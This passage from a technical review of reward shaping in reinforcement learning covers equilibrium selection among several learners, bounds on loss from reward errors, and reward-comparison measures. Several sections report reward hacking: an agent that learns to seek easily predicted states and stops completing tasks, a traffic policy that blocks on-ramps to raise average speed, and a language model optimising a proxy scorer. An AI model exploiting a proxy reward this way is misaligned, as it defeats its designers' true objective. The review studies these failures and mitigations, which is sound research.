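R_i is the total reward of attempt i, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The algorithm makes the actions in attempts with a positive A_i more likely. Now suppose every attempt in a group fails. They all have the same task reward C and differ only in their prediction rewards, so R_i = C + λs_i, where s_i is the change in prediction score over the attempt. Subtracting the mean removes C, which leaves

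A_i = λ(s_i − mean of s) / (λ × standard deviation of s + ε) ≈ (s_i − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

Because λ cancels, if four failed attempts have s-values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the attempt with the highest s-value gets A = 1.34 whether λ is 0.1 or 0.001. If one of four attempts succeeds and earns 10 and the others earn nothing, the successful one gets A = 1.73. A slightly better prediction in a failed attempt thus counts almost as much as completing the task. Wang's implementation compared individual steps from all the attempts together, which allowed even larger values of A. In failed groups, these reached magnitudes of 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 without the division.

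The agents also received a small penalty for invalid actions, so λ cancels only while differences in the prediction rewards are much larger than differences in this penalty. Wang tested λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the success rate ended at 1% or less in all three runs.

With the standard version of the algorithm, the 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose to 34% after 25 training steps, then fell to zero at step 85. The smallest model reached zero at step 30 and the largest at step 65. By the end, the 4-billion-parameter agent's predictions were almost always right, but its episodes ran to the 50-step limit without completing the task. Wang compares this to the "dark room problem", a philosophical puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprise wouldn't just stay in a dark room. The process reinforces itself because an agent that seeks out predictable situations succeeds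 less often, which produces more groups in which only the predictions matter.

Removing the prediction reward late in training did not reverse the collapse. In one run, λ fell gradually to zero, but the collapse had begun while λ was still about 0.07. A faster schedule that removed the reward during the early improvement prevented the collapse, and that run ended at 40%.

In the most informative comparison, Wang changed a single setting, keeping the prediction reward and the subtraction of the mean but leaving out the division by the standard deviation. Success at the end of training was 51.6%, compared with 1.0% for the collapsed agent and 49.5% for an ordinary agent without the prediction reward. An agent trained without either the division or the prediction reward reached 52.6%. Leaving out the division made the reward harmless, but there is no sign that the predictions helped the agent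 succeed.

Another control replaced the prediction scores with random potentials that varied as much from step to step but that the agent could not influence. The final success rate was 23.4%, about half the ordinary agent's. Amplified noise alone therefore reduced success, but the collapse to zero seems to have also required a signal that the agent could exploit. Devlin and Kudenko's agents eventually overcame their random potentials, but they stored their values in simple tables, and their algorithm did not amplify the noise.

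Wang also used the predictions as an auxiliary loss instead of a reward. This improved the agent's success rate, but apparently because of the additional training updates and not the content of the forecast. In a final test on 140 household tasks, the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 68.6%, compared with 42.9% for the ordinary agent from the same random seed. An agent trained on correct predictions shuffled among the wrong situations reached 81.4%, and one trained on strings of random words reached 87.1%. Extra computation without any prediction target gave 48.6%, close to the ordinary result.

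The evidence for the collapse is stronger than for these smaller differences. The collapse occurred at all three model sizes and also in the online shop, where success fell from 60.4% to 1.0% in the easier version and from 29.2% to 0.5% in the harder one. Of four other algorithms with the same prediction reward, only the one that also divided by a standard deviation within each group collapsed, which shows that this division matters. But many arms had only one random seed, and all the main results come from one family of models (Qwen3) and one way of scoring predictions. The auxiliary loss was not reliably safe either. In the largest model, training on the correct predictions led to complete collapse in two of three runs, while the third reached 85%.

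## Why shaping can change which equilibrium several learners reach

A single Q-learner with a correctly built potential eventually finds the best policy, no matter how bad the forecast is, as long as it keeps exploring. With several learners, a bad forecast can permanently lower the agents' rewards, even if the designer keeps the potential fixed, matches the discount factors and sets the final potential to zero. Shaping does not change the game's Nash equilibria, but the agents may settle in a worse one.

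### The equilibria stay the same

To see why the equilibria survive, pick one agent, i, and hold the policies of all the others fixed. The others then act like part of a stationary environment, so agent i faces an ordinary one-agent problem and the cancellation argument applies. Write π₋ᵢ for the others' policies and Φᵢ for agent i's own potential. For every policy πᵢ that agent i might follow,

V′ᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φᵢ(s)

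If agent i switches from πᵢ to some other policy σᵢ, the potential drops out of the difference:

V′ᵢ(s; σᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − V′ᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(s; σᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

Shaping therefore leaves the gain or loss from every such switch unchanged, so the shaped and unshaped games have the same Nash equilibria. This holds even if the agents use different potentials, such as when one agent's potential comes from an excellent forecast, another's comes from a terrible one, and a third agent has no shaping.

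Devlin and Kudenko published this result in 2011, while Lu and colleagues had a similar article under review. Lu and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other form of shaping signal changes the equilibria of some game. Their proof takes the two-route construction described earlier and adds other players whose actions have no effect. Garrido-Merchán stresses in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) that each potential must depend on the state and not on the other agents' actions.

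Abboud and Gal needed a different argument because their learned signal replaces the true reward, so there is nothing to cancel. They prove that an agent's best policies against fixed partners stay the same if the learned reward ranks every pair of possible episodes in the same order as the true reward. The theorem assumes a deterministic environment, and its conclusion can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose three outcomes are truly worth 0, 6 and 10, and the learned reward scores them 0, 1 and 10, which preserves their order. One action always leads to the middle outcome, while a partner's random choice makes another lead to the worst or the best with equal probability. The true reward favors the first action, because 6 is more than the second action's average of 5, but the learned reward favors the second, because it scores the first at only 1. Partners that explore do choose at random,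 and a neural network is also unlikely to rank every pair of episodes correctly.

### Why learners can end up in a different equilibrium

Equilibria can differ in value, and independent learners are not guaranteed to reach the best one. Shaping changes which actions an agent tries. This affects what its partners experience and learn, which changes the problem the first agent faces.

In the stag hunt, a standard example, two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. With Garrido-Merchán's payoffs, they get 4 each if both hunt stag, a hare hunter always gets 3, and a lone stag hunter gets 1. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. If a hunter expects its partner to hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p + (1 − p), which is more than the 3 from hunting hare only if p is above 2/3.

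*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes learners that act on such an expectation and adjust it towards what the partner does. If both agents' expectations start above 2/3, they settle on stag, and if both start below, they settle on hare. In either case, each agent's choices confirm the other's expectation. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. Here the hare equilibrium has the larger basin, even though its payoff is lower.

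Continued exploration can make this worse. Garrido-Merchán calculated the long-run behavior of agents that take turns revising their choice and usually, but not always, pick the action with the higher payoff. At a moderate level of randomness, both hunted hare 85% of the time and both hunted stag 11.5% of the time. With very little randomness, both hunted hare 99.995% of the time. More training can't help, since these are long-run figures.

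A different learning rule might change which equilibrium the agents reach. For a two-stage stag hunt, the theory in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) predicts that the same kind of rule leads to hare, while a rule designed to favor outcomes that are better for everyone leads to stag. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that, for methods that adjust policies by gradient steps, convergence near a stable equilibrium doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach.

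A fixed potential is equivalent to a set of starting Q-values, so it moves the agents' starting point, possibly into a different basin of attraction, without changing the basins themselves. In the one-step stag hunt, a potential over states can't favor stag directly, because it gives both actions the same starting value. It has more influence if the agents pass through intermediate states, because an early action can then lead to a state with a high predicted value.

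### A coordination game with a safe option

Devlin and Kudenko's 2011 experiment used a game of this kind, which Grześ later adapted. The first agent chooses between a safe route, worth 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, each agent then picks one of two actions, and the outcome is worth 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. The safe route and both ways of matching are equilibria, but a mismatch isn't.

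The game has six states: the start, the risky state where the agents must match, the safe state, and one state for each of the three outcomes. The "good" potential was 5 at the start, 10 in the risky state, 15 after a match and 0 elsewhere. The "bad" potential was the same, except that it was 0 after a match and 15 after a mismatch. There was no discounting, so if the potential is zero after the episode ends, the shaping rewards are as follows.

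| Outcome | True reward | Shaping rewards, good potential | Shaping rewards, bad potential | Return with either potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 10 | 5, 5, −15 | 5, −10, 0 | 5 |
| Mismatch | −10 | 5, −10, 0 | 5, 5, −15 | −15 |
| Safe route | 9 | −5, 0, 0 | −5, 0, 0 | 4 |

Both potentials lower every return by 5, so a match is still the best outcome and a mismatch is still the worst. The potentials differ only in the timing of rewards. The bad potential adds a reward for a mismatch and subtracts it one step later.

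Devlin and Kudenko trained independent Q-learners for 100,000 episodes and repeated each condition 100 times. The agents reached the best outcome 72% of the time without shaping, always with the good potential, and never with the bad one. After 2,000 episodes, agents with the good potential were already more likely to play optimally than unshaped agents were at any point in training.

The agents with the bad potential settled on the safe route after about 10,000 episodes, while the unshaped agents took 29,000 to converge. An experimenter who measured only convergence time would therefore have concluded that the bad forecast helped.

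Early mistakes matter so much here because the agents have to learn to match before the first agent gives up on the risky route. If they match with probability p, that route is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), which is more than 9 only if p is above 0.95. At first the agents act more or less at random, so p is about 0.5 and the route is worth about 0. A bad potential delays learning in the risky state, and the delay becomes permanent once the first agent stops going there, because the second agent then rarely gets a chance to practice.

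In another condition, Devlin and Kudenko gave agents bonuses of 5, 10 and 30 for entering the start, the risky state and the mismatch state, and subtracted nothing when they left. The agents learned to mismatch consistently. Excluding the starting bonus, which is the same for every route, a mismatch was now worth −10 + 10 + 30 = 30, compared with 20 for a match and 9 for the safe route. Neither agent could gain by switching, so the bonuses had made the worst outcome an equilibrium.

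Such bonuses are common in practice. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) gives the example of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game that researchers use as a test environment. The game's built-in shaping rewards are bonuses for particular events, and the equilibrium guarantee doesn't cover them.

The labels "good" and "bad" also depended on the learners. In his thesis, *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin (2013) repeated the experiment with a reward of 5 for the safe route, the value he and Kudenko had used to test random potentials. This should make coordination easier, because the risky route is then better whenever p is above 0.75. But the agents trained for only 500 episodes, with a high learning rate and exploration that faded quickly, and they rarely found the best outcome without shaping.

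With these settings, the potential that encouraged a mismatch did better on average than the one that encouraged a match. Devlin explains that it drew the agents into the risky state more often, which gave them more chances to discover that matching is rewarded. A third potential, which rose along the safe route, led the agents to the safe outcome every time. In the thesis, then, whether the forecast led the agents to the risky state mattered more than whether it was right about what they should do there. By contrast, in the 2011 experiment, the same wrong forecast had reduced optimal play from 72% to 0%.

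Some researchers therefore treat the choice of equilibrium as part of the design problem. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) notes that a fixed shaping function can lead agents to less desirable equilibria. It proposes choosing the function's parameters with a separate optimization that aims for a better equilibrium.

### One shaped agent leading another

A designer may control only one of the agents. *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) tested whether shaping one agent could lead an unshaped partner to cooperate. In each round, each agent received 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 4 and the other received 0. The state was the pair of actions from the previous round. In a single round, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, but repeated play allows others.

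Sixteen deterministic strategies use only the previous round. Babes and colleagues checked which of them are best responses to a copy of themselves from every state, including states the agents would reach only by accident. Of the three that passed, one always defects, one cooperates only after a round of mutual cooperation, and one, called Pavlov, cooperates whenever both agents made the same choice in the previous round. Pavlov had by far the highest average reward. If one of two Pavlov agents defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation.

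The potential of each state was the return an agent could expect if both agents played Pavlov from then on. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.9, and ignoring exploration, that return is 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 after the agents have made the same choice and 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28 after they have made different ones. Permanent mutual defection is worth only 10. The potential is therefore a forecast that the partner will cooperate in the long run, and this forecast may be badly wrong at the beginning.

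This wrong forecast can still be useful. In the equivalent version without shaping rewards, which Babes and colleagues used, the agent starts with all its Q-values near 30. If it defects against another defector, the low reward lowers its estimate for defecting, and it soon tries cooperating again. An agent whose Q-values start at zero has no such reason to switch, because even a reward of 1 makes defecting look better than an action it hasn't tried.

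Babes and colleagues ran each pairing of agents 1,000 times, with 40,000 rounds per run. The table shows average rewards per round over the last 5,000 rounds. Tit for tat, included for comparison, is a fixed strategy that copies the partner's previous action.

| Agent | Partner is a Q-learner: 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Partner always cooperates: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner without shaping | 1.507 | 2.781 | 2.923 | 3.965 |
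| Q-learner with shaping | 2.253 | 2.786 | 2.811 | 3.965 |
| Tit for tat | 2.926 | 2.930 | 2.933 | 3.000 |

Shaping mainly improved the bad runs. It raised the 25th percentile by about half, hardly changed the median and slightly lowered the 75th percentile. Babes and colleagues describe the result as consistent convergence to cooperation. This overstates the result, because a quarter of the runs still averaged 2.253 or less, well below the 3 that steady cooperation would bring.

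Tit for tat was better at leading the Q-learner, but it earned only 3 against a partner that always cooperated. The shaped agent learned to exploit that partner and earned nearly 4, just like the unshaped one. This matches the theory, which says that a potential can't permanently change the agent's best response to a fixed partner.

The same property limits how long the shaped agent can lead. Its learning rate was 0.01 and its partner's was 0.02. Babes and colleagues warn that if the partner learns too slowly, the shaped agent adapts to the partner first and loses its advantage. The forecast's effect has to last long enough for the partner to respond.

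Other ways of changing a single agent can have larger effects, but without the same guarantee. Peysakhovich and Lerer gave an agent a share of its partner's reward as well as its own. In a two-player stag hunt, one such agent helped almost as much as two. Sharing rewards changes the game, though. In some five-player versions of the stag hunt, even many such agents made little difference.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), one agent learns to influence how another agent learns, which is different from reward shaping despite the similar name. When language models played a repeated stag hunt, nine of ten ordinary runs ended with both agents hunting hare, and the average reward was 1.30 per step. In five runs with one influencing agent, both agents consistently ended up hunting stag, and the average rose to about 3.96. The samples are small, but the results support the idea that one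 agent can move a pair to a better equilibrium. They don't show that a potential can do it as reliably.

### Individually sensible plans that conflict

In the cases so far, a designer could have improved the potential by choosing different numbers. The problem is harder if each agent has its own forecast and the forecasts conflict, even though each would be sensible for an agent acting alone. Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, created such a conflict in a grid of seven rooms, where two agents had to collect six flags and then go to a goal. When both had arrived, each received a reward of 100 for every flag the team had collected. Each agent could see only its own position and the flags it had picked up.

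A planning program produced a list of steps for each agent, such as entering a room or taking a flag. The potential rose with each completed step, up to 600, the largest possible reward. An agent that left its plan kept the potential of the last planned step it had reached. The potential was zero at the end of the episode.

In one condition, the program planned for both agents together and divided the flags between them. In another, it planned for each agent as if that agent were alone, so both plans included all six flags. Agents following these individual plans would both go to the same flag second. The agent that arrived later could no longer complete its next step and would get no further shaping rewards.

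Devlin and Kudenko repeated each condition 30 times. Every kind of shaping they tried, including the conflicting plans, led to significantly higher final returns than no shaping. The agents with joint plans did best and consistently collected all six flags. With individual plans, the first agent usually ignored its plan and went straight to the goal, while the second collected all six flags. This took longer, which lowered the return because the discount factor was 0.99. At that rate, a reward of 600 is discounted to about 363 after 50 steps and 220 after 100.

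The first agent probably had little reason to change its behavior on its own. The team was already getting all six flags, and taking one wouldn't shorten the second agent's trip unless that agent also learned a new route. In a few runs the first agent collected one or two flags, always from the end of the second agent's plan. Making the agents compete for reward got the first agent to take part, but the teams then stopped collecting all the flags.

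More exploration helped somewhat. Devlin and Kudenko started all Q-values at 600 instead of zero, so that untried actions looked attractive. The agents with individual plans then typically learned to divide the flags, but less reliably than the agents with joint plans. Their improvement over the version that started at zero narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). They also took longer to learn than that version, though less time than unshaped agents that started at 600. When the number of flags increased to twelve, training was so slow that Devlin and Kudenko completed only one run.

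Reducing the conflict between the plans was more practical. In one condition, each agent planned to collect only five flags, and four flags were in both plans. In another, each planned to collect only four, and two were in both plans. The agents learned faster when there were fewer conflicts and when the conflicts came later. When the Q-values started at zero, fewer conflicts also improved the final result. But agents would normally need some coordination to make plans that overlap less, and individual planning was meant to avoid coordination.

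Devlin and Kudenko also added a third agent to the twelve-flag version. Unshaped teams did significantly worse than they had with two agents, as one might expect with another learner. Teams with individual plans did about as well as they had with two agents, even though each agent's plan still ignored the others. The third agent started in the middle of the map, near the flags the first two had competed for most, so each agent now had some flags it could reliably reach first.

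## What an error costs when the forecast changes the objective

A wrong potential doesn't change a game's equilibria, though it can lead several agents to a worse one. A forecast that enters the reward directly can remove a good equilibrium or create a bad one. The size of the error limits the loss for a single agent, but with several agents a tiny error can lose nearly all of the achievable return.

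### Which errors change the best policy

Let r be the true reward and r̂ the reward the agents train on. The two differ if a learned signal with some wrong values replaces the true reward. They also differ if a designer adds a forecast as a bonus, even if the forecast is perfect, as in the corridor. The effect of the difference depends on how it varies.

| Error | Best policies | Effect of more training |
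|---|---|---|
| Fixed error inside a potential | Unchanged | Corrects it |
| Fresh noise that averages zero for every action | Unchanged | Averages it out |
| Error that depends on the state or action | May change | Does not remove it |
| Error that agents can seek out | May change | Makes it worse |

An error in a fixed potential cancels along with the rest of the potential, whether there is one agent or several.

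Fresh noise changes at random on every step and averages zero whatever the agent does. It doesn't change any policy's expected return, but it makes returns harder to estimate. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and is independent from step to step, it adds σ²/(1 − γ²) to the variance of the return, or about 5.3 when σ = 1 and γ = 0.9. In an otherwise deterministic environment, it would then take about 2,100 episodes to estimate a policy's return with a standard error of 0.05, whereas a single episode would give the exact return without the noise. Some algorithms also amplify noise, as in Wang's experiment with random potentials.

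A neural network usually makes the same error each time it receives the same input, so the error doesn't average out over repeated visits. An average error of zero across all states doesn't help either, because the agent can favor the states that the network overrates.

An error that is the same everywhere is harmless if the task never ends. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1). If the task ends, shaping is guaranteed to be harmless only when the potential is zero in the final state, and this one isn't. If a forecast lowers every reward in the left-right example by 4, left is worth 2 instead of 6, and right, which takes two steps, is worth −4 + 0.9 × 6 = 1.4 instead of 9. The agent now goes left because the episode ends after one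 step, so it loses the 4 only once.

Errors that agents can seek out also depend on the state or action, but they may not show up before training. The forecast may be accurate everywhere the untrained agent goes and badly wrong somewhere it can learn to reach. Wang's agents, for example, learned to seek out situations that were easy to predict.

### The most that one agent can lose

Suppose r̂ never differs from r by more than ε on any step. The two returns of any given policy then differ by at most

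ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

Let π* be the best policy for the true reward and π̂ the best for the reward used in training, and write V and V̂ for the corresponding returns. Then

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − ε/(1 − γ) ≥ V̂(π*) − ε/(1 − γ) ≥ V(π*) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

The middle step holds because π̂ is the best policy for r̂. The other two steps each allow for the largest possible error, ε/(1 − γ), since r̂ may make π̂ look too good and the truly optimal policy look too bad. The agent therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) states as a lemma.

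A made-up example shows that the loss can come close to this limit. An agent picks one of two options and repeats it forever, with γ = 0.9. The true rewards are 1.00 and 0.81 per step, but the agent trains on estimates of 0.90 and 0.91, each off by ε = 0.1. It therefore picks the worse option and gets a return of 8.1 instead of 10, a loss of 1.9 against a limit of 2. With γ = 0.99, the loss would be 19 against a limit of 20, but the best return would be 100, so the agent would still lose 19% of it.

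If the true value of the worse option were below 0.80, the same errors could not make it look better, and the agent would lose nothing. More generally, the agent still finds an optimal policy if the value of every suboptimal policy is more than 2ε/(1 − γ) below the optimum.

The limit is often too pessimistic for a bonus. In the corridor, a bonus with weight 0.09 leaves the agent's behavior correct. But the bonus can reach 0.09 per step, so the limit is 1.8, more than the agent could earn in total.

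A better calculation first subtracts the closest potential-based signal from the shaping signal, since that part causes no loss. ε then only has to bound what remains. For example, if a designer leaves γ out of a potential-based signal and the potential never exceeds M in absolute value, the remainder is at most (1 − γ)M per step, and the loss is at most 2M, however close γ is to 1.

### Several agents

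The argument also applies to games if we compare one agent's policies while holding the other agents' policies fixed. Suppose the agents have reached an equilibrium of the game with rewards r̂, and agent i considers switching to another policy. The switch would not increase agent i's return under r̂. Each policy's true return differs from its return under r̂ by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the switch gains at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in the true game.

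The policies therefore form an approximate equilibrium of the true game, in which no agent can gain more than a set amount by changing only its own policy. *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (2010) uses the one-shot version, where the amount is 2ε. *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan, 2021) proves the result for stochastic games and also covers agents that plan with an inaccurate model of the environment. If the model assigns at most a share δ of the probability to the wrong next states, and rewards span a range of 1, the possible gain rises by 2γδ/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9, a δ of 0.01 adds 1.8, while an ε of 0.01 adds 0.2. Errors in predicting the next state can thus raise the possible gain much more than errors of the same size in the reward.

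This guarantee doesn't cover the agents' total reward. In a made-up stag hunt that the agents play once, for example, the forecast underrates hunting stag by 0.1 and overrates hunting hare by 0.1.

| Own action | Partner's action | True reward | Reward used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 10 | 9.9 |
| Stag | Hare | 0 | −0.1 |
| Hare | Stag | 9.9 | 10 |
| Hare | Hare | 1 | 1.1 |

In the true game, both hunting stag is an equilibrium. With the training rewards, hare is better whatever the partner does, so both agents hunt hare. Each gets 1 instead of 10, so an error of 0.1 reduces each agent's reward by 9. The guarantee still holds, since it only means that neither agent could gain more than 0.2 by switching alone. An agent that switched to stag alone would lose 1, because both hunting hare is also an exact equilibrium of the true game.

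If one controller chose both agents' actions to maximise their total reward, the error would do no harm, because two stag hunters would still appear to earn 19.8 together and two hare hunters only 2.2. The damage occurs because each agent chooses separately and would lose almost nothing by leaving its partner. Errors of at most ε can't remove a good equilibrium if any switch by one agent would lower that agent's return by more than 2ε/(1 − γ), or 2ε in a game played once. Here an agent that switches loses 0.1, so errors below 0.05 can't remove the equilibrium. In Garrido-Merchán's version, where a stag hunter gets 4 and a hare hunter 3, the limit is 0.5.

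Even if the equilibrium remains, it can become harder to reach. In the true game, hunting stag is the better choice if the partner does so with a probability above 91%. Errors of 0.04 in the same directions raise this threshold to 98%. An independent learner is much less likely to start out expecting a probability that high.

An approximate equilibrium may also be far from any true one. Murphy gives a game with a single true equilibrium and an approximate one in which the agents' actions differ from those in the true equilibrium and their rewards are very different. Subramanian and colleagues say they don't know whether the returns in their approximate equilibria are generally close to those in some true equilibrium. The study of perturbation-resilient games assumes that every approximate equilibrium is near a true one, but a designer would have to check that this holds for their game.

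Subramanian and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for games between two agents with opposed rewards. Each agent there has a policy that secures some value v whatever the opponent does. An agent that could gain at most α by switching to that policy must already be getting at least v − α. A small reward error therefore can't cause a large loss, unlike in the stag hunt, where an agent's reward depends heavily on its partner's cooperation.

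### Errors that training finds

These limits hold only if the error is bounded in every state. Learned forecasts rarely have such a bound, and a low average error on test data doesn't provide one, because training takes the agent to other states. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found in *Correlated Proxies* that realistic imperfect rewards can differ from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, so they start from a different assumption.

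"Correlated Proxies: A New Definition and Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking" calls the reward used in training a proxy and compares it with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must have a correlation ρ above zero with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits, but elsewhere it can be wrong by any amount. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy and ending up with a lower true return than the base policy's.

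In one example, a policy controls a few autonomous cars among human drivers in a traffic simulator. The true reward falls as total commuting time rises, and the proxy reward is average speed. The two rewards are correlated under normal driving. The policy that maximised average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Their main theorem limits how much the true reward can suffer as a policy moves away from the base policy. Let μ be the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each combination of state and action. The distance between a new policy π and the base policy is

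χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_base)² / μ_base

The sum runs over all states and actions. Dividing by μ_base makes it expensive to go often where the base policy rarely goes. Let d be the improvement in the average proxy reward and D the improvement in the average true reward, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. The theorem states that

D ≥ (1/ρ) [ d − √((1 − ρ²)χ²) ]

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Subtracting ρ times the true reward from the proxy leaves a remainder with variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the new policy can change the remainder's average by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Any proxy improvement beyond that must come from the true reward.

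For example, let ρ = 0.8, and suppose the base policy spends 1% of its time in some set of states and the new policy spends 10% there, with the proportions otherwise unchanged. Then χ² is about 0.82, and the theorem guarantees a true improvement once the proxy has improved by 0.54 standard deviations. If the new policy spends half its time there, the guarantee requires a proxy improvement of 2.95 standard deviations. The theorem also assumes that the new policy never does anything the base policy never does, because the correlation provides no information about such behavior.

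Laidlaw and colleagues used the result to design a training method that subtracts a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy return. They tested it in the traffic simulator, in simulations of pandemic policy and insulin dosing, on a language model, and in a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. For the language model, the proxy reward came from a small network that scores responses, and the true reward came from a larger one. The table gives median true returns over five random seeds.

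| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every task, training on the proxy alone produced a worse policy than the base policy, even though the proxy was correlated with the true reward. The penalty prevented this, but in the pandemic simulation it also prevented most of the possible improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some environments their lower limit stays at or below zero even though a better policy exists.

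A more common penalty compares the actions the two policies choose in each state, not the states they reach. It failed to improve on the base policy in the pandemic and insulin tasks. Giving slightly less insulin each time changes each action only a little, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

These results are partly a best case, because the table uses the penalty weight that gave the highest true return in each task. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that a designer who can't observe the true reward can't choose the weight this way. They instead train against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. For any such reward, the true improvement is at least

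D ≥ ρd − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − d²)

In the example with χ² = 0.82, a proxy improvement of 0.8 guarantees a true improvement of 0.39 under the more exact calculation, compared with 0.32 under the earlier theorem. But both guaranteed improvements become positive at the same point, when d exceeds √((1 − ρ²)χ²).

Liu and colleagues also have to guess the correlation, and they write that there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen correlation ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. They found that policies from the original method sometimes visited states that the base policy never visited. The network that estimates how far the policies differ had received too little training, so the penalty failed where it mattered most. Training that network more greatly reduced these visits.

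This theory covers only one learner. In a game, the states an agent visits also depend on its partners. Even if the agent stays close to its base policy, partners that keep learning can take it into states where nobody has checked the forecast.

### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Ideally, a designer could compare a learned reward with the true one before training any agents on it. Subtracting one from the other is a poor test. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but leaves the best policies the same. Adding a shaping term based on a fixed potential can also make a large difference to the rewards without changing the best policies. Conversely, two rewards that are both close to zero can differ very little and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

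Gleave and colleagues' measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first removes the effect of potentials. It replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

The average is over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn independently. If the reward contains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the first two terms in the brackets cancel the parts of it that depend on s and s′, and the third removes the remaining constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

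For one agent, this distance D_EPIC limits the loss from training on the wrong reward to

16K‖r‖₂ D_EPIC / (1 − γ)

Here ‖r‖₂ measures the size of the true reward, and K reflects how well the chosen transitions cover those that the best policies for the two rewards would use. If the test covers all transitions equally, K can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For 100 states and 4 actions, that is 40,000, so the limit may be too loose to be useful.

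Gleave and colleagues showed why coverage matters with a reward they called Mirage. In a maze, it matched the true reward except near one state far from the goal, where it was higher than at the goal. On transitions from a random policy, Mirage had an EPIC distance of 0.017 from the true reward, so it looked better than a reward learned by regression, which had a distance of 0.036. But agents trained on Mirage got an average true return of −30.4, while those trained on the regression reward got −5.47, close to the −5.19 from training on the true reward. When the test combined transitions from a random policy and an expert, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397. The expert's actions took the agent around the wall, and random actions then moved it off the expert's path, often bringing it near the misleading state.

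EPIC also combines states and actions that may never occur together. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that this tests a learned reward outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate. Their alternative uses the environment's transition probabilities.

*STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) develops a family of distances that also use these probabilities. One version starts from any policy π, computes its value function V_π, and replaces each reward with the average of R + γV_π(s′) − V_π(s) over the possible next states. This is potential-based shaping with V_π as the potential, and it gives the same result for any two rewards that differ only by such shaping. The rewards are then rescaled to a standard size, and the distance is the difference between them. It is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all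 policies in the same order. The distance also bounds the worst-case loss from above and below, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small loss.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. Their measure of the distance between two rewards had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss from training on the wrong one, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for Wulfe and colleagues' measure. The distance was harder to estimate in a continuous environment. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimate was about 0.90 for two rewards that differed only by a potential, which should have had a distance of zero. The estimate for two opposite rewards was 1.71, so the estimates still ranked the pairs sensibly, but their absolute values were misleading.

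Skalse and colleagues leave the extension to games for future work, and the stag hunt shows why it is difficult. Across the four outcomes, the true and training rewards have a correlation of about 0.9998, or a distance of only 0.011 on EPIC's scale. Yet each agent loses 90% of its reward when trained on the wrong one.

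## How accurate a forecast must be to speed up learning

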